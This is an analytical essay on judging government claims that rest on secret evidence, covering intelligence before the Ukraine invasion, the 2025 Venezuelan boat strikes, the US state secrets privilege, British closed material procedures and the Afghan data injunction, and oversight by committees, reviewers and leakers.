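Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, anyone could buy satellite pictures of the Russian troops or watch videos of tanks on trains. These showed that Russia could invade but not that it would, and some analysts thought Putin was bluffing to win concessions. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic.

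The best-known argument about evidence took place at a State Department briefing on 3 February. Ned Price, the department's spokesman, said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as an excuse to invade. Matt Lee, an Associated Press reporter, asked what evidence there was. Price answered that he had just given it, meaning that the government had declassified the claim. Lee replied that this was not evidence and mentioned the weapons that Iraq had turned out not to have. Price then suggested that people who doubted the American and British governments might prefer to find solace in Russian statements. He later apologised to Lee for that remark.

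Lee's question was fair, and the invasion three weeks later doesn't make Price's answer any better. When officials declassify a conclusion, listeners learn that the officials are willing to make it public, which is worth something, but not how the officials reached it.

Much of the American government's evidence is still secret. Officials have since told journalists that they knew Russia's war plans in unusual detail, and the invasion confirmed the main points, including the advance on Kyiv from Belarus. The elaborate film they had warned of never appeared, though Bellingcat, an investigative group that uses public sources, exposed some cruder scenes staged in eastern Ukraine shortly before the war. Officials had said that they were publicising such plots partly to prevent them. Russia may therefore have dropped the plan after the publicity, or the intelligence may have been wrong.

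American officials were worse at predicting what would happen next. Many expected Kyiv to fall within days. Shirky's distinction between secrets and mysteries explains this quite well, since Russia's plan was written down somewhere and the strength of Ukrainian resistance was not.

### Claims from 2025

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to deport Venezuelans who he said belonged to the gang Tren de Aragua. He stated in his proclamation that the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela. Outsiders could talk to the deported men's families, many of whom denied that the men had any link to the gang, but they had little way of knowing what Maduro had ordered.

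Intelligence analysts were in a better position. In an assessment dated April, a few weeks after the proclamation, they judged that the Maduro government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly disagreed and thought that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members to migrate. The US government released the assessment in May, after a freedom of information request. The release showed that most of the agencies did not share the president's view, but it did not prove them right, since intelligence agencies can agree and still be wrong, as they were about Iraq.

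That September the American military began destroying boats that it said were carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later also in the eastern Pacific. The first strike killed 11 people, and by the end of the year the strikes had killed more than 100. Officials called the dead "narco-terrorists" and said that intelligence had identified the boats. They released mainly short videos, which showed a boat exploding but not who was aboard or what it was carrying. Each strike also destroyed much of the evidence that could have confirmed or refuted the claim.

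Some evidence survived the strikes. The Dominican navy said it had recovered packages of cocaine from one of the boats. Associated Press reporters who visited Venezuelan fishing villages heard that several of the dead had been smuggling drugs, but that most were poor labourers or fishermen on their first few trips, not gang leaders. Two men survived a strike in October. The United States sent one home to Ecuador, which released him because it had no evidence that he had committed a crime there. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of Congress, said after a classified briefing that the military did not think it had to identify the people on a boat before striking it.

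There is fair evidence that some of the boats carried drugs, but the public evidence that officials knew who the dead were is poor, and whether any of this made the strikes lawful is still disputed. The president also said that each boat destroyed saved 25,000 American lives, a claim that can be tested without secret information. About 80,000 people died of drug overdoses in the United States in 2024, mostly from fentanyl, which comes mainly through Mexico. If the president's figure were right, destroying four boats would have saved 100,000 lives, more than the total number of overdose deaths that year.

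### Why these cases give no base rate

The failures and successes above do not give a success rate for secret claims in general, because nobody has drawn a random sample of them, and the known cases are unusual in several ways.

The people who hold secret files influence which ones are released and when. Hanyok's study appeared in a classified NSA journal in 2001. According to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, senior NSA officials tried to keep it secret because they feared comparisons with Iraq, and the agency released it in 2005 after a researcher's request and a newspaper story. Other records have also been slow to come out. The accident report behind *United States v. Reynolds*, a 1953 Supreme Court case, became public only around the end of the century.

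Even official inquiries see only a selection of the evidence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence received more than 30,000 pages in response to its requests, but the White House refused to show it the president's daily intelligence briefings on Iraq, so it could not fully determine what policymakers had heard. The survey group in Iraq could not examine every weapons store and had to pick the most likely ones.

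Failures also attract investigations and books, while claims that turn out to be true are often forgotten. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials make 1,000 claims from secret evidence and 100 of them are false. Because failures lead to inquiries, the evidence comes out for 20 per cent of the false claims but only 5 per cent of the true ones. The public then learns the truth about 20 false claims and 45 true ones, so 31 per cent of the tested claims are false, compared with 10 per cent of all the claims. If people remember half of those failures and a tenth of those successes, about 69 per cent of the claims they remember are false. An agency that releases mainly its successes would lower these percentages. A listener can't correct for these effects without knowing the size of each.

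Most claims are never tested. Some are too vague to test, and others concern events that the claim itself may have prevented. If the American warnings had persuaded Putin to call off the invasion, many people would now remember them as a false alarm. The claims that are tested tend to be ones that somebody outside the government has the power to investigate. Nifong's case collapsed largely because defence lawyers could demand his evidence, but nobody can demand the evidence behind a minister's briefing.

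### Which signs were visible at the time?

The older cases may still help if the good claims looked different from the bad ones before anyone knew the answer. The table compares the five older cases on three signs that outsiders could have looked for.

| Claim | Could outsiders test it soon? | Dissent that the public could hear from people with access | What the speaker wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
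| Second Tonkin attack | Hardly | None from the ships; Herrick's doubts stayed secret | Authority to use force | False |
| Iraq's weapons | Yes, through inspectors | On the nuclear evidence, but not on the trailers | Support for a war | Mostly false |
| 54 plots | In part, for the few cases described | Yes, from two senators on the intelligence committee | To keep the programme | Much weaker for phone records |
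| Julius Rosenberg | In part, through cross-examination | None on whether he was a spy | A conviction | True that he spied |
| Invasion of Ukraine | Yes, within weeks | Yes, from allied governments | Allied unity against Russia | True |

Whether the speaker had something to gain does little to separate the true claims from the false ones, because every speaker did. What the speaker stood to lose by being wrong helps a little more. Biden would have looked foolish within weeks if Russia had sent its troops home, whereas McNamara could expect the intercepts to stay secret for years. But Powell also risked his reputation on evidence that an invading army would soon be able to check. He probably believed most of it, and fear of exposure restrains a speaker only if he suspects he is wrong.

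Dissenters, too, have been right in some cases and wrong in others. The CIA believed that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges, but analysts at the State and Energy Departments thought they were for ordinary rockets. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* describes how administration officials played down this disagreement, though newspapers had reported it and Powell mentioned it in his speech. In June 2013 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who had seen the classified material, said they knew of no evidence that the phone records had produced unique intelligence. The dissenters were right in both cases. Before the invasion of Ukraine, French and German officials had good intelligence of their own but doubted that Putin would attack. The head of the French armed forces later admitted that the Americans had been right and that his own services had thought an invasion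 would be too damaging for Russia.

The difference may lie in what the dissenters disputed. The energy specialists knew about centrifuges, and Wyden and Udall could see that the promised cases were missing from the file. The French agreed about the troops but disagreed about what one man would decide. Dissent over what the evidence is, or over a technical point in the dissenter's own field, probably deserves more weight than dissent over somebody's intentions. However, this rule fits the known cases so well that there is reason to be suspicious of it.

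Specific claims were no more likely to be true than vague ones. Powell named sites, weights and quantities, and many of them were wrong. But inspectors could check specific claims, and listeners could then take the findings into account. Suppose that on 5 February a listener was 80 per cent sure that Iraq had active weapons programmes. He might have thought that inspectors had a 40 per cent chance of finding nothing by early March if the programmes existed, and a 95 per cent chance if they didn't. After hearing Blix and ElBaradei, he should have been about 63 per cent sure. He could have made this adjustment before the war began, without any secret information. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, many intelligence analysts did not regard the inspectors' failure to find active programmes as significant.

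Some of the other signs are visible only in hindsight. Herrick's message and the email about Curveball are damning now, but no outsider could have used them at the time. Patterns in so few cases can also arise by chance. Three of the five claims in the table turned out badly and two turned out well. A yes-or-no sign as random as a coin toss has a 1 in 16 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other. Someone who tries ten such signs has about a 48 per cent chance of finding at least one that does, and can easily invent an explanation for it afterwards.

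A fairer test would choose the signs of reliability before the evidence came out. Researchers could list every claim of undisclosed intelligence made at State Department briefings over a year, record how specific each one was, who disputed it and what the speaker stood to lose, and then wait for the evidence. They would have to report the claims that nobody could ever check as a separate group, which might well be the largest.

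## What can courts do with evidence that one side may not see?

When a minister cites a secret file, the public cannot check it, but a judge can order officials to produce it and answer questions about it. The officials ask her to believe them because of what they have seen. If she reads their evidence and gives her reasons in a sealed judgment, she puts the losing party and the public in a similar position, because they have to take her reasons on trust.

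If an American court accepts that evidence in a civil case is a state secret, it normally removes the evidence from the case, so neither side can use it. A British court can instead keep it as closed evidence, which the court considers but withholds from one party and the public.

### The state secrets privilege

The modern American rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). It works roughly like this:

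1. Only the government can claim the privilege. The head of the department that holds the material must claim it formally, after considering the matter personally.
2. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that producing the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret.
3. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should look at the claim. But once she is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no need is great enough to override the privilege.
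4. If the circumstances alone show the danger, she should not insist on reading the evidence, even by herself in her office.
5. If the claim succeeds, the case goes on without the evidence, or ends if it cannot.

Dismissing a case under the state secrets privilege can be harsh. Khalid El-Masri, a German citizen, sued over his secret imprisonment by the CIA, and an American court dismissed his case on this ground in 2006. Six years later, in a case he brought against Macedonia, the European Court of Human Rights found his account proven beyond reasonable doubt. In March 2025 the Justice Department claimed the privilege to avoid giving a federal judge details of that month's deportation flights.

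In a criminal case, a government that withholds material the defendant might need for his defence may have to let him go. The justices in *Reynolds* refused to extend this rule to civil cases, where the government is a defendant only because it has agreed to let people sue it.

Under the privilege, a judge takes the officials' word on whether the material contains something dangerous to reveal. This is a fairly narrow question, and she could often settle it by reading the material.

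### The accident report in Reynolds

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment. One of its engines caught fire, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. Three of the dead were civilian observers, whose widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

The Secretary of the Air Force claimed privilege because the plane had been on "a highly secret mission". The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that releasing the material would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows question the three surviving crew members about anything unclassified.

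The trial judge ordered the government to show him the report so that he could decide for himself. The government refused, so he treated its negligence as proven and awarded damages, and an appeals court upheld this. The Supreme Court reversed, with three justices dissenting. The majority reasoned that the plane had been testing secret electronics, so there was a reasonable danger that the report would mention them. They also thought that the widows could manage without the report, because nothing suggested that the electronics had caused the crash and the survivors could describe what happened.

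The majority borrowed this approach from the privilege against self-incrimination. A court cannot make a witness reveal an incriminating answer just to prove that it would incriminate him. The comparison is rather weak, because the witness loses his protection by answering, whereas a military secret is still a secret after another trustworthy person has read it.

The government declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the observers found it in 2000. According to Barry Siegel's history of the case, described in ABA Journal's *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book*, the report held no secrets but did contain signs of negligence. Mechanics had not fitted heat shields that the Air Force had ordered to prevent engine fires. A surviving crew member might well have been unaware of this, so the majority had probably underestimated how much the widows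 needed the report.

The widows and heirs returned to the Supreme Court in 2003. They argued in their petition, quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, that "the Air Force's affidavits were false". The Court declined to reopen the case, so the families sued in a lower court, alleging fraud, and lost on appeal in 2005. The appeals judges thought the Air Force might have meant that the report would reveal how a B-29 worked, not that it described the secret electronics. On that reading the affidavits were not clearly false, and a court needs very strong evidence of fraud to reopen a 50-year-old judgment.

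That reading is possible, because the chief lawyer had also mentioned flying safety, and an air force may want crews to speak frankly to accident investigators even when no secret equipment is involved. But the justices had upheld the claim because of the electronics, so even if every word was defensible, the Air Force led them to expect something that the report did not contain. Louis Fisher, a constitutional scholar, thinks the Court would have done better to let the widows win or to examine the report in private, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *In the Name of National Security*.

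One famous case is little evidence of how often officials misuse the privilege. But a rule that discourages judges from looking at the evidence does nothing to reduce unsupported claims, because officials can say a report contains secrets even when it doesn't.

### The British closed material procedure

British courts first used closed evidence in immigration and terrorism cases, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 extended it to civil cases generally. For example, a man might sue the government for helping a foreign state imprison him, and the government's defence might depend on intelligence reports.

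The government first asks the judge for a closed procedure. She may agree if the case would otherwise force someone to disclose material that would damage national security, and if a closed procedure serves "the fair and effective administration of justice". The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, then appoints a special advocate. This is a security-cleared lawyer who represents the man's interests in the closed part of the case but is not responsible to him as an ordinary lawyer would be.

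The special advocate can talk to the man freely before reading the closed evidence. After that, the advocate needs the judge's permission to communicate with him about the case, though the man can still write to the advocate. The advocate reads all the evidence and argues that some of the closed material should be open. The judge must let the government withhold whatever would damage national security if disclosed, but she has to consider ordering a summary, called a gist, that tells the man as much as is safe.

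When the court hears the closed evidence, the man and his own lawyers leave the room. The special advocate stays, questions the government's witnesses and argues about what the evidence proves. The judge then writes an open judgment and usually a closed one, which the man cannot read.

A good special advocate can catch contradictions in the evidence or show that a supposed secret is already in the newspapers. But the advocate can't easily use facts that only the man knows. For example, an intelligence report might place him at a meeting in Karachi on 4 March, when he was in a Birmingham hospital having his appendix out. He could quickly answer the allegation if he knew the date, but the advocate who has seen it has no reason to suspect he was in hospital and may not be able to ask him.

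### How much must the excluded person be told?

The European Court of Human Rights considered this question in *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009). The case concerned foreign nationals whom Britain had detained without trial on suspicion of terrorism after the September 11 attacks. A tribunal had reviewed their detention using closed evidence and special advocates.

The Court accepted that a special advocate could partly make up for the missing disclosure, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. If the open allegations were specific enough, he could answer them without seeing the closed evidence behind them. But if they were only general assertions, and the decision rested solely or to a decisive degree on closed evidence, the review was unfair.

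The Court applied this test to nine of the men and found that five had received a fair review and four had not. The open material in those five cases included meetings with named suspects at stated times and places, or purchases of particular telecommunications equipment. Two of the other four were told little more than that they allegedly belonged to extremist groups. The remaining two had seen evidence about money they were said to have raised, but the evidence connecting it to terrorism was closed. They could explain where the money came from, but could not see the evidence on the most important issue, its link to terrorism.

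Later that year Britain's highest court applied the same rule to control orders, which imposed restrictions such as curfews on terrorism suspects. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, agreed reluctantly, because he thought the European judges were wrong to insist on disclosure even when nothing the suspect said could make a difference. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, pointed out that a court often can't be confident that it has such a case. A judge who feels sure has heard only one side, and the suspect might have an answer that nobody else in the room could think of.

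In 2011, however, the UK Supreme Court decided that an immigration officer suing his employer for discrimination had no absolute right to such a gist, because he was seeking compensation and his liberty was not at stake.

### The classified filing in the TikTok case

In 2024 Congress passed a law that would in effect ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. When TikTok challenged the law, the government filed classified material that TikTok's lawyers could read only in redacted form. Lawfare reports that they objected and suggested that the court could instead appoint a special master, an outside official who would help it offset the unfairness. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that heard the case, allowed the government to file the material but upheld the law based only on the public filings.

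In January 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court also decided *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) without considering the classified evidence, as it noted in a one-sentence footnote. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased with this choice. He said secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns" because the government must usually disclose its evidence so that the other side can try to show it is untrue. He thought there might be a way to use classified evidence that preserved this opportunity, and suggested that Congress or the committee that writes court rules might look for one. Straight Arrow News' *Supreme Court justices express concern about ‘secret evidence’ in TikTok case* reports that he had mentioned at the hearing that American allies often let opposing lawyers see such material.

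Anyone can check whether the public record supports the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning, so on this point the public did not have to trust the justices much. The Court ignored the secret file, but officials still benefited from being well informed without having to show what they knew, because the Court gave "substantial respect" to the government's judgment, in an area where information is hard to get, that China might use ByteDance to obtain Americans' data.

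The D.C. Circuit also accepted the government's fear that China would secretly manipulate what Americans saw on TikTok, though the government admitted that it had no specific intelligence of this happening in the United States. The court observed that the lack of evidence might only reflect the government's limited ability to monitor the platform. Even with limited monitoring, finding nothing is some evidence that no manipulation occurred. If officials would have noticed such manipulation 30 per cent of the time, noticing nothing should lower a 50 per cent belief that it had occurred to about 41 per cent. The judges also had evidence that ByteDance had censored content outside China at the Chinese government's request, and TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content for that government. The Supreme Court upheld the law because of the concerns about data alone.

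### The Afghan data injunction

In February 2022 someone at Britain's Ministry of Defence sent a spreadsheet outside the government. It appeared to cover about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, but it held details from more than 18,500 applications, according to UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy say MPs*. The applicants had said the Taliban might harm them because of their work with the British.

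The ministry found out about the leak in August 2023, when part of the data appeared on Facebook, and asked the High Court to ban publication. The judge went further than the ministry had first asked and granted a super-injunction, which also banned people from revealing that the order existed. It was apparently the first super-injunction to apply to everyone in the world, according to ICLR's *Comments on the MOD Afghan data leak superinjunction case*.

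Another judge, Martin Chamberlain, then took over. He continued the order that November, relying on the ministry's secret assessment, as he explains in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited* (Chamberlain, 2025). The ministry saw a real risk that the Taliban did not yet know of the leak, would obtain the data if they heard about it, and could then kill or injure many thousands of people. Chamberlain warned that the order created a "scrutiny vacuum", because nobody outside could debate what the government was doing about the leak.

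By May 2024 the government had decided to offer relocation to about 20,000 people, at a likely cost of several billion pounds. Chamberlain had by then heard lawyers question a ministry official, and he decided to lift the order. He thought that the assessments based uncertain judgements on other uncertain judgements, and that secrecy might be causing deaths. If the Taliban already had the data, the people on the list needed a warning that the order prevented them from getting.

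Invented numbers make his worry clearer. If each of the ministry's three steps had a 60 per cent chance of being right, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have only about a 22 per cent chance, and there would be a 40 per cent chance that the Taliban already knew of the leak. On these numbers, keeping the secret was not obviously the cautious choice, although a 22 per cent chance of thousands of deaths could easily justify an injunction.

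The Court of Appeal overruled him that July. It said he had failed to compare what would happen with and without the order. It held that, on the "undisputed evidence", lifting the order would make it virtually certain that the Taliban got the data. That evidence was probably undisputed in part because the newspapers had no intelligence service of their own to check it.

The ministry later commissioned a new review from Paul Rimmer, a retired official with a background in intelligence who had not worked on the policy. *The Independent Policy Review* (Rimmer, 2025) drew on published reports and on interviews with United Nations staff, foreign allies, Afghans living in Britain and others. The table compares his findings with what the courts had accepted.

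| Question | What the courts accepted in 2023 and 2024 | What Rimmer found in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Would the Taliban get the data if they heard of it? | A real risk, and later a virtual certainty | Publicity would make them more interested; no clear evidence that they already had it |
| How much would the data help them? | It would help them to find the applicants | Probably little, since they had the former government's records |
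| Would they attack people for being on the list? | They could kill or injure many thousands | Unlikely, though killings of former officials continued |

Chamberlain lifted the order on 15 July 2025, after the ministry itself asked him to. He attributed the change in the assessments partly to the passage of time and partly to information that Rimmer had gathered.

Rimmer thought the threat had probably fallen since the first months of Taliban rule, but those months were in 2021, well before anyone asked for the injunction. The Taliban had also held the old government's records since 2021, and people in Afghan communities often already knew who had worked for whom. The original assessors could probably have considered both points in 2023.

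The two assessments also contradict each other less than they seem to, because a real risk can be quite unlikely. If the chance of a massacre is 5 per cent, one official can truthfully tell a court that thousands could die, and another can truthfully report that they probably won't. A government witness told a parliamentary committee that continuing the order had been right given the risk as people then understood it, and that Rimmer's review had "established a different risk appetite", according to a UK Parliament transcript. Judging how likely an attack is requires intelligence, but deciding how much risk to accept is a political choice, and the order kept the public out of that decision too.

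Rimmer could be wrong too. He described much of his evidence as anecdotal and said it was impossible to determine definitively how useful the data would be. The published version of his review is a gist that repeatedly refers to "[certain individuals]", so readers cannot tell exactly who he thought was in less danger. The court also expressed less doubt than Rimmer had. Chamberlain (2025) called the review "not equivocal" in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Others*, a ruling given in closed session eight days before he lifted the order, although he had also seen a fuller version of the review.

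At that closed hearing, special advocates for some of the Afghans asked to tell their clients' ordinary lawyers what was going on, so that somebody could argue for keeping the order, which both main parties now wanted to lift. Chamberlain refused, because the news might reach the Taliban and because consulting the Afghans would delay the end of a serious restriction on the press. He thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that any of them could successfully challenge Rimmer's conclusions, because the law leaves little room to dispute official assessments, to which the courts had also deferred when they kept the order in force.

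Three days earlier, the Court of Appeal had ruled on appeals by some of the same Afghans about the relocation policy. Doughty Street Chambers' *Secret Court of Appeal judgment addressing the Afghan data leak is opened* (2025) reports that neither the Afghans nor their ordinary lawyers knew the appeals were taking place. *A and Others* concerned detention, so its rule did not automatically protect them, but people who don't know about a hearing cannot give an advocate any instructions.

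The courts have since published most of these rulings. Readers can now see that Chamberlain doubted the ministry's case a year before it collapsed, and they can judge his reasoning. Few ministers leave such a clear record. But a High Court order from July 2026, *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Limited and others*, lets the ministry keep parts of the evidence redacted, and the list of redactions is also confidential.

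### How much should judges defer to officials?

One argument for deferring to officials is that they know more than judges. An analyst who has followed the Taliban for years is a database-expert, because she has more evidence than a judge, and an analyst-expert, because she has more practice in weighing it. She may also see danger in a detail that looks harmless to anyone else, such as a date from which the Taliban could work out which informant had talked. If a judge wrongly publishes that date, no later ruling can undo the damage. Another argument is that voters can remove a minister who makes bad predictions but cannot remove a judge, though this argument is weaker when the voters don't know about the prediction.

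Judges are good at weighing evidence largely because two opposing parties normally test it first. A judge who reads a secret file alone can stop officials from inventing support, but she can't easily tell what they left out. If the officials chose the contents to suit their case, even an honest and able judge's verdict may be little better evidence than the word of a minister who sometimes bluffs, yet people would probably trust the verdict much more.

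Deference may also make officials careless, because they have less reason to check the evidence themselves if judges accept their claims without reading it. Lying to a court is riskier than lying at a press conference, but the punishment is uncertain. In 2009 a federal judge revived a lawsuit he had dismissed on secrecy grounds, because he had concluded that the CIA had committed fraud on the court. The government settled, and the judge withdrew his earlier opinions.

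How much a judge should defer to officials depends on what she has to decide. She needs no special training to see whether an accident report describes secret equipment, so the Supreme Court had little reason to defer to the Air Force in *Reynolds* without reading the report. Predicting what the Taliban would do with a list of names is much harder, so a judge has good reason to give officials' views a lot of weight on that question.

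Courts can draw the line between fact and judgment in the government's favour. TikTok had proposed that Oracle, an American company, check its source code. The D.C. Circuit treated the dispute over whether this would be enough as a matter of "judgment, not of fact", and so left it to the government. But how much a company can find by inspecting code depends largely on technical facts that engineers could have testified about.

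Even when deference is reasonable, a judge can ask how officials reached their prediction. The Court of Appeal told Chamberlain to review the Afghan order at least every three months, but for most of the following year the evidence he received gave him insufficient reason to lift it. The evidence changed after someone new questioned people outside the ministry. Chamberlain did not receive a statement explaining which of Rimmer's material the original assessors could have used until July 2025. A court could ask at the first hearing for such a statement and for a second assessment by someone who had not worked on the policy, without having to publish any of the evidence.

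## How can a secret claim be checked without publishing the secret?

Most secret claims never come before a judge, so listeners need other ways to check whether they are well founded. Carl Shulman answered Benjamin's question about when to defer in a post on another blog, Overcoming Bias. The *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* dates the post, *Should we Defer to Secret Evidence?*, to 15 January 2007. It is short, and more than half of the words are Benjamin's, but it names two strategies.

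One approach is to put unusually trustworthy people where the secrets are in advance. Shulman's post mentions judges with life tenure, bipartisan committees, and auditors-general, who check a government's accounts and report on them. Another is to punish false claims after they come to light, with harsher penalties for those that were less likely to be discovered. Cryptographers offer a third approach, which the post does not mention. They have found ways for a speaker to prove a few limited facts about a secret to anyone, without first finding a reader everyone trusts.

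### Sending someone else to look

A legislature's intelligence committee meets in private, reads classified reports and questions officials. Its members then tell other legislators and the public as much as the rules allow. Inspectors go to a site and collect evidence themselves. An independent reviewer, such as Rimmer in the Afghan case, reads the files, interviews people and publishes a report that leaves the secrets out. (Special advocates do something similar in court, but for one party instead of the public.)

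How much an independent check helps depends on how often the checker would approve an unsupported claim. In the earlier model of bluffing, a minister with an unsupported-claim rate of 0.3 raised a listener's confidence from 30 to 50 per cent. Suppose a committee then reads the file and announces that it supports him. The committee always approves a supported claim and approves an unsupported one with probability c. An unsupported claim now gets through with probability 0.3 × c, because the minister must make it and the committee must approve it. If the committee would approve 8 in 10 such claims, the listener's confidence should rise only to about 53 per cent. If it would approve 1 in 10, his confidence should rise to 73 per cent, close to the 77 per cent that would be justified if the minister never bluffed.

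A committee can't detect a false claim if officials choose what it reads. The political theorist Rahul Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), notes that most members of the Senate intelligence committee learned from the news media that President Bush had authorised warrantless wiretaps. Sagar expects officials to withhold information like this regularly, because they have the most to fear from committees with many critics on them.

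Inspectors depend less on what officials give them if they can choose where to look. Suppose a government declares 200 sealed containers of nuclear material, and 10 of them are empty. Inspectors who open 30 at random have about an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container, whereas a government that picks the 30 itself can show them only full ones. But inspectors can only sample what the government has declared or what they manage to find.

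The checkers' interests also matter, and readers of Shulman's post disagreed about them. One commenter saw no reason to think that members of Congress from outside the president's party were especially trustworthy. He granted that agreement is usually more credible between people with opposed interests, but doubted that the parties' interests differ much on foreign policy. Someone replied that a group drawn from both parties is more trustworthy than either party alone, because somebody in it has a reason to expose a false claim. The same person conceded that the opposition adds little if it agrees with the policy or fears looking unpatriotic. The Gulf of Tonkin vote, in which only two senators were opposed, suggests that the opposition adds little when a check is most needed.

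Finally, the checkers must be free to disagree in public. In 2011 Wyden warned on the Senate floor that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law. He could not say what the interpretation was, and most people found out only when Snowden leaked documents two years later. A reviewer whom the government can dismiss may also hesitate to disagree. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left the board, which had criticised the phone records programme, without a quorum.

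When a reviewer checks secret evidence, a mixed verdict is often a sign of independent judgment. In 2016 David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined four kinds of bulk surveillance with a small security-cleared team. His *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* found a proven operational case for three of them, but not yet for the fourth, large-scale hacking of devices. Readers still had to take the secret parts on trust, but a reviewer who approved whatever the agencies showed him would probably have approved all four.

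### Who checks the checkers?

Sagar thinks oversight committees would have a deeper problem even with better access and better-chosen members. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that a legislature protects the public because at least one member will be discerning enough to notice a conspiracy and honest enough to tell the voters. But a member of a secret committee is not allowed to tell them. The committee has to decide as a group what to release, presumably by majority vote. A majority from the president's party may help him hide abuses, while a majority from the other party may release things that embarrass him but that he had good reason to keep secret. On Sagar's view, oversight therefore moves the danger of abuse from officials to overseers. Without the secrets, citizens cannot tell whether the overseers are doing their job. He thinks an independent regulator would have the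 same problem.

The Senate's work on Iraq partly supports him. The committee did not compare officials' public statements with the intelligence until its 2008 report, after the Democrats had won control of the Senate. Sagar also reports that, during the earlier inquiry, committee staff said they could not find any of the analysts who had supposedly felt political pressure. Richard Kerr, who had worked in intelligence, replied, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you."

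But the objection shows only that citizens can't verify a particular verdict. They can still learn a lot about c without seeing any secrets. For example, they can find out who appoints the overseers, whether a minority may publish its own report, and what happened to the last member who dissented. In *Why states have no right to privacy*, the political philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska (2018) answers Sagar by proposing several reforms. She would put opposition members on oversight committees, and cites Germany, where the majority and minority parties take turns chairing the committee. Where both parties are too partisan, a panel of independent experts could take over. Committees could also have the power to subpoena documents, and be kept small so that officials have less excuse to worry about leaks.

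She also suggests several stages of oversight. But a second body adds little assurance if it reads only the papers that officials chose for the first, just as a second minister adds little by citing the same report.

Sagar also rejects blanket disbelief. Citizens let the state keep secrets because they accept that some information has to be secret, so he thinks they would contradict themselves if they ignored evidence merely because it was secret. He then says that, short of extreme scepticism, such evidence "must trump the independent judgment of citizens". This doesn't follow, because a listener can give some weight to his own judgement as well as to a minister's claim, and the model of bluffing is meant for doing that.

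He considers and rejects another check, a lie-detector test of whether leaders sincerely believe that their policy would survive publicity. Even a perfect test would only separate honest mistakes from deliberate deceit, and an official who is convinced that he is right would nearly always pass, as Powell might well have in February 2003.

### Leaks and whistleblowers

According to Sagar, the public learned about the wiretaps, the secret transfers of prisoners and the interrogations at Guantánamo Bay from newspapers, after someone inside the government leaked the information. He calls this circumvention, and its great advantage is that it does not depend on the good faith of the officials under suspicion.

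Sagar finds three faults with leaking. It is illegal, and a state could hardly legalise it, since one part of the government would then be authorising people to release what another part had told them to protect. Leakers and reporters decide what is safe to publish, though nobody elected them. And if the source is anonymous, readers must still trust someone whose evidence they cannot see. Judith Miller's reports in The New York Times on Iraq's weapons relied on anonymous sources and helped to make the case for war. Sagar takes some comfort from the fact that other journalists exposed her methods. This does show that competing journalists can check each other's work, but they exposed her methods only after the invasion.

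A leaker's claims are much easier to check if he hands over the documents than if he only describes them. Others can then look for forgeries, ask officials about specific pages and notice what the leaker misread. But he may have picked the most damaging pages, so his selection should be treated with the same caution as a government's.

A whistleblower who goes public under his own name lets people judge his motives, which addresses some of Sagar's worries about legitimacy. But he may lose his career or go to prison. The law could instead protect people who take their evidence only to an official overseer, but then the public would again have to trust the overseer. Sagar concludes that democracies rely on the prudence and integrity of a few individuals, though he doesn't present this as satisfactory.

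### Can citizens approve of what they may not see?

Critics of state secrecy often say that it cannot be democratic at all, because citizens cannot authorise what they do not know about. Mokrosinska thinks that this misunderstands how democratic authority works. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Citizens have a duty to obey a democratic decision because of the procedure that produced it, and not because its content is good. (Philosophers call such authority content-independent.)
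2. So to authorise decisions, citizens need to know and accept the procedure and its limits, but they need not know what each decision says.
3. If they need not know the content, it makes no difference whether they are ignorant of it because they never looked or because the state is hiding it.
4. So citizens can authorise secret policies.

She restricts this to shallow secrets, whose existence the public knows about. Citizens know that intelligence services watch terrorism suspects, for example, though not whom they watch or how. A deep secret is one whose existence is hidden, such as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Nobody can demand an account of a programme they have never heard of, so deep secrets lack democratic authority, even if they are sometimes justified. Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, adds that a government cannot make secrecy legitimate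 just by showing that it is necessary. One of her examples is Poland's refusal to confirm or deny that it had hosted secret CIA prisons. In her terms, necessity might vindicate what a government did, but the government would still have acted outside its democratic authority.

The weak point is step 2, because citizens authorise secret decisions only within limits and cannot see whether a particular decision stays within them. Mokrosinska accepts this problem and relies on oversight committees and later disclosure to solve it, so her argument works only if Sagar is at least partly wrong about these checks. Santoro and Kumar (2024) make the condition explicit in *Liberty, Secrecy, and the Right of Assessment*, arguing that a government may use secrecy to interfere with someone's rights only if that person can assess the circumstances afterwards.

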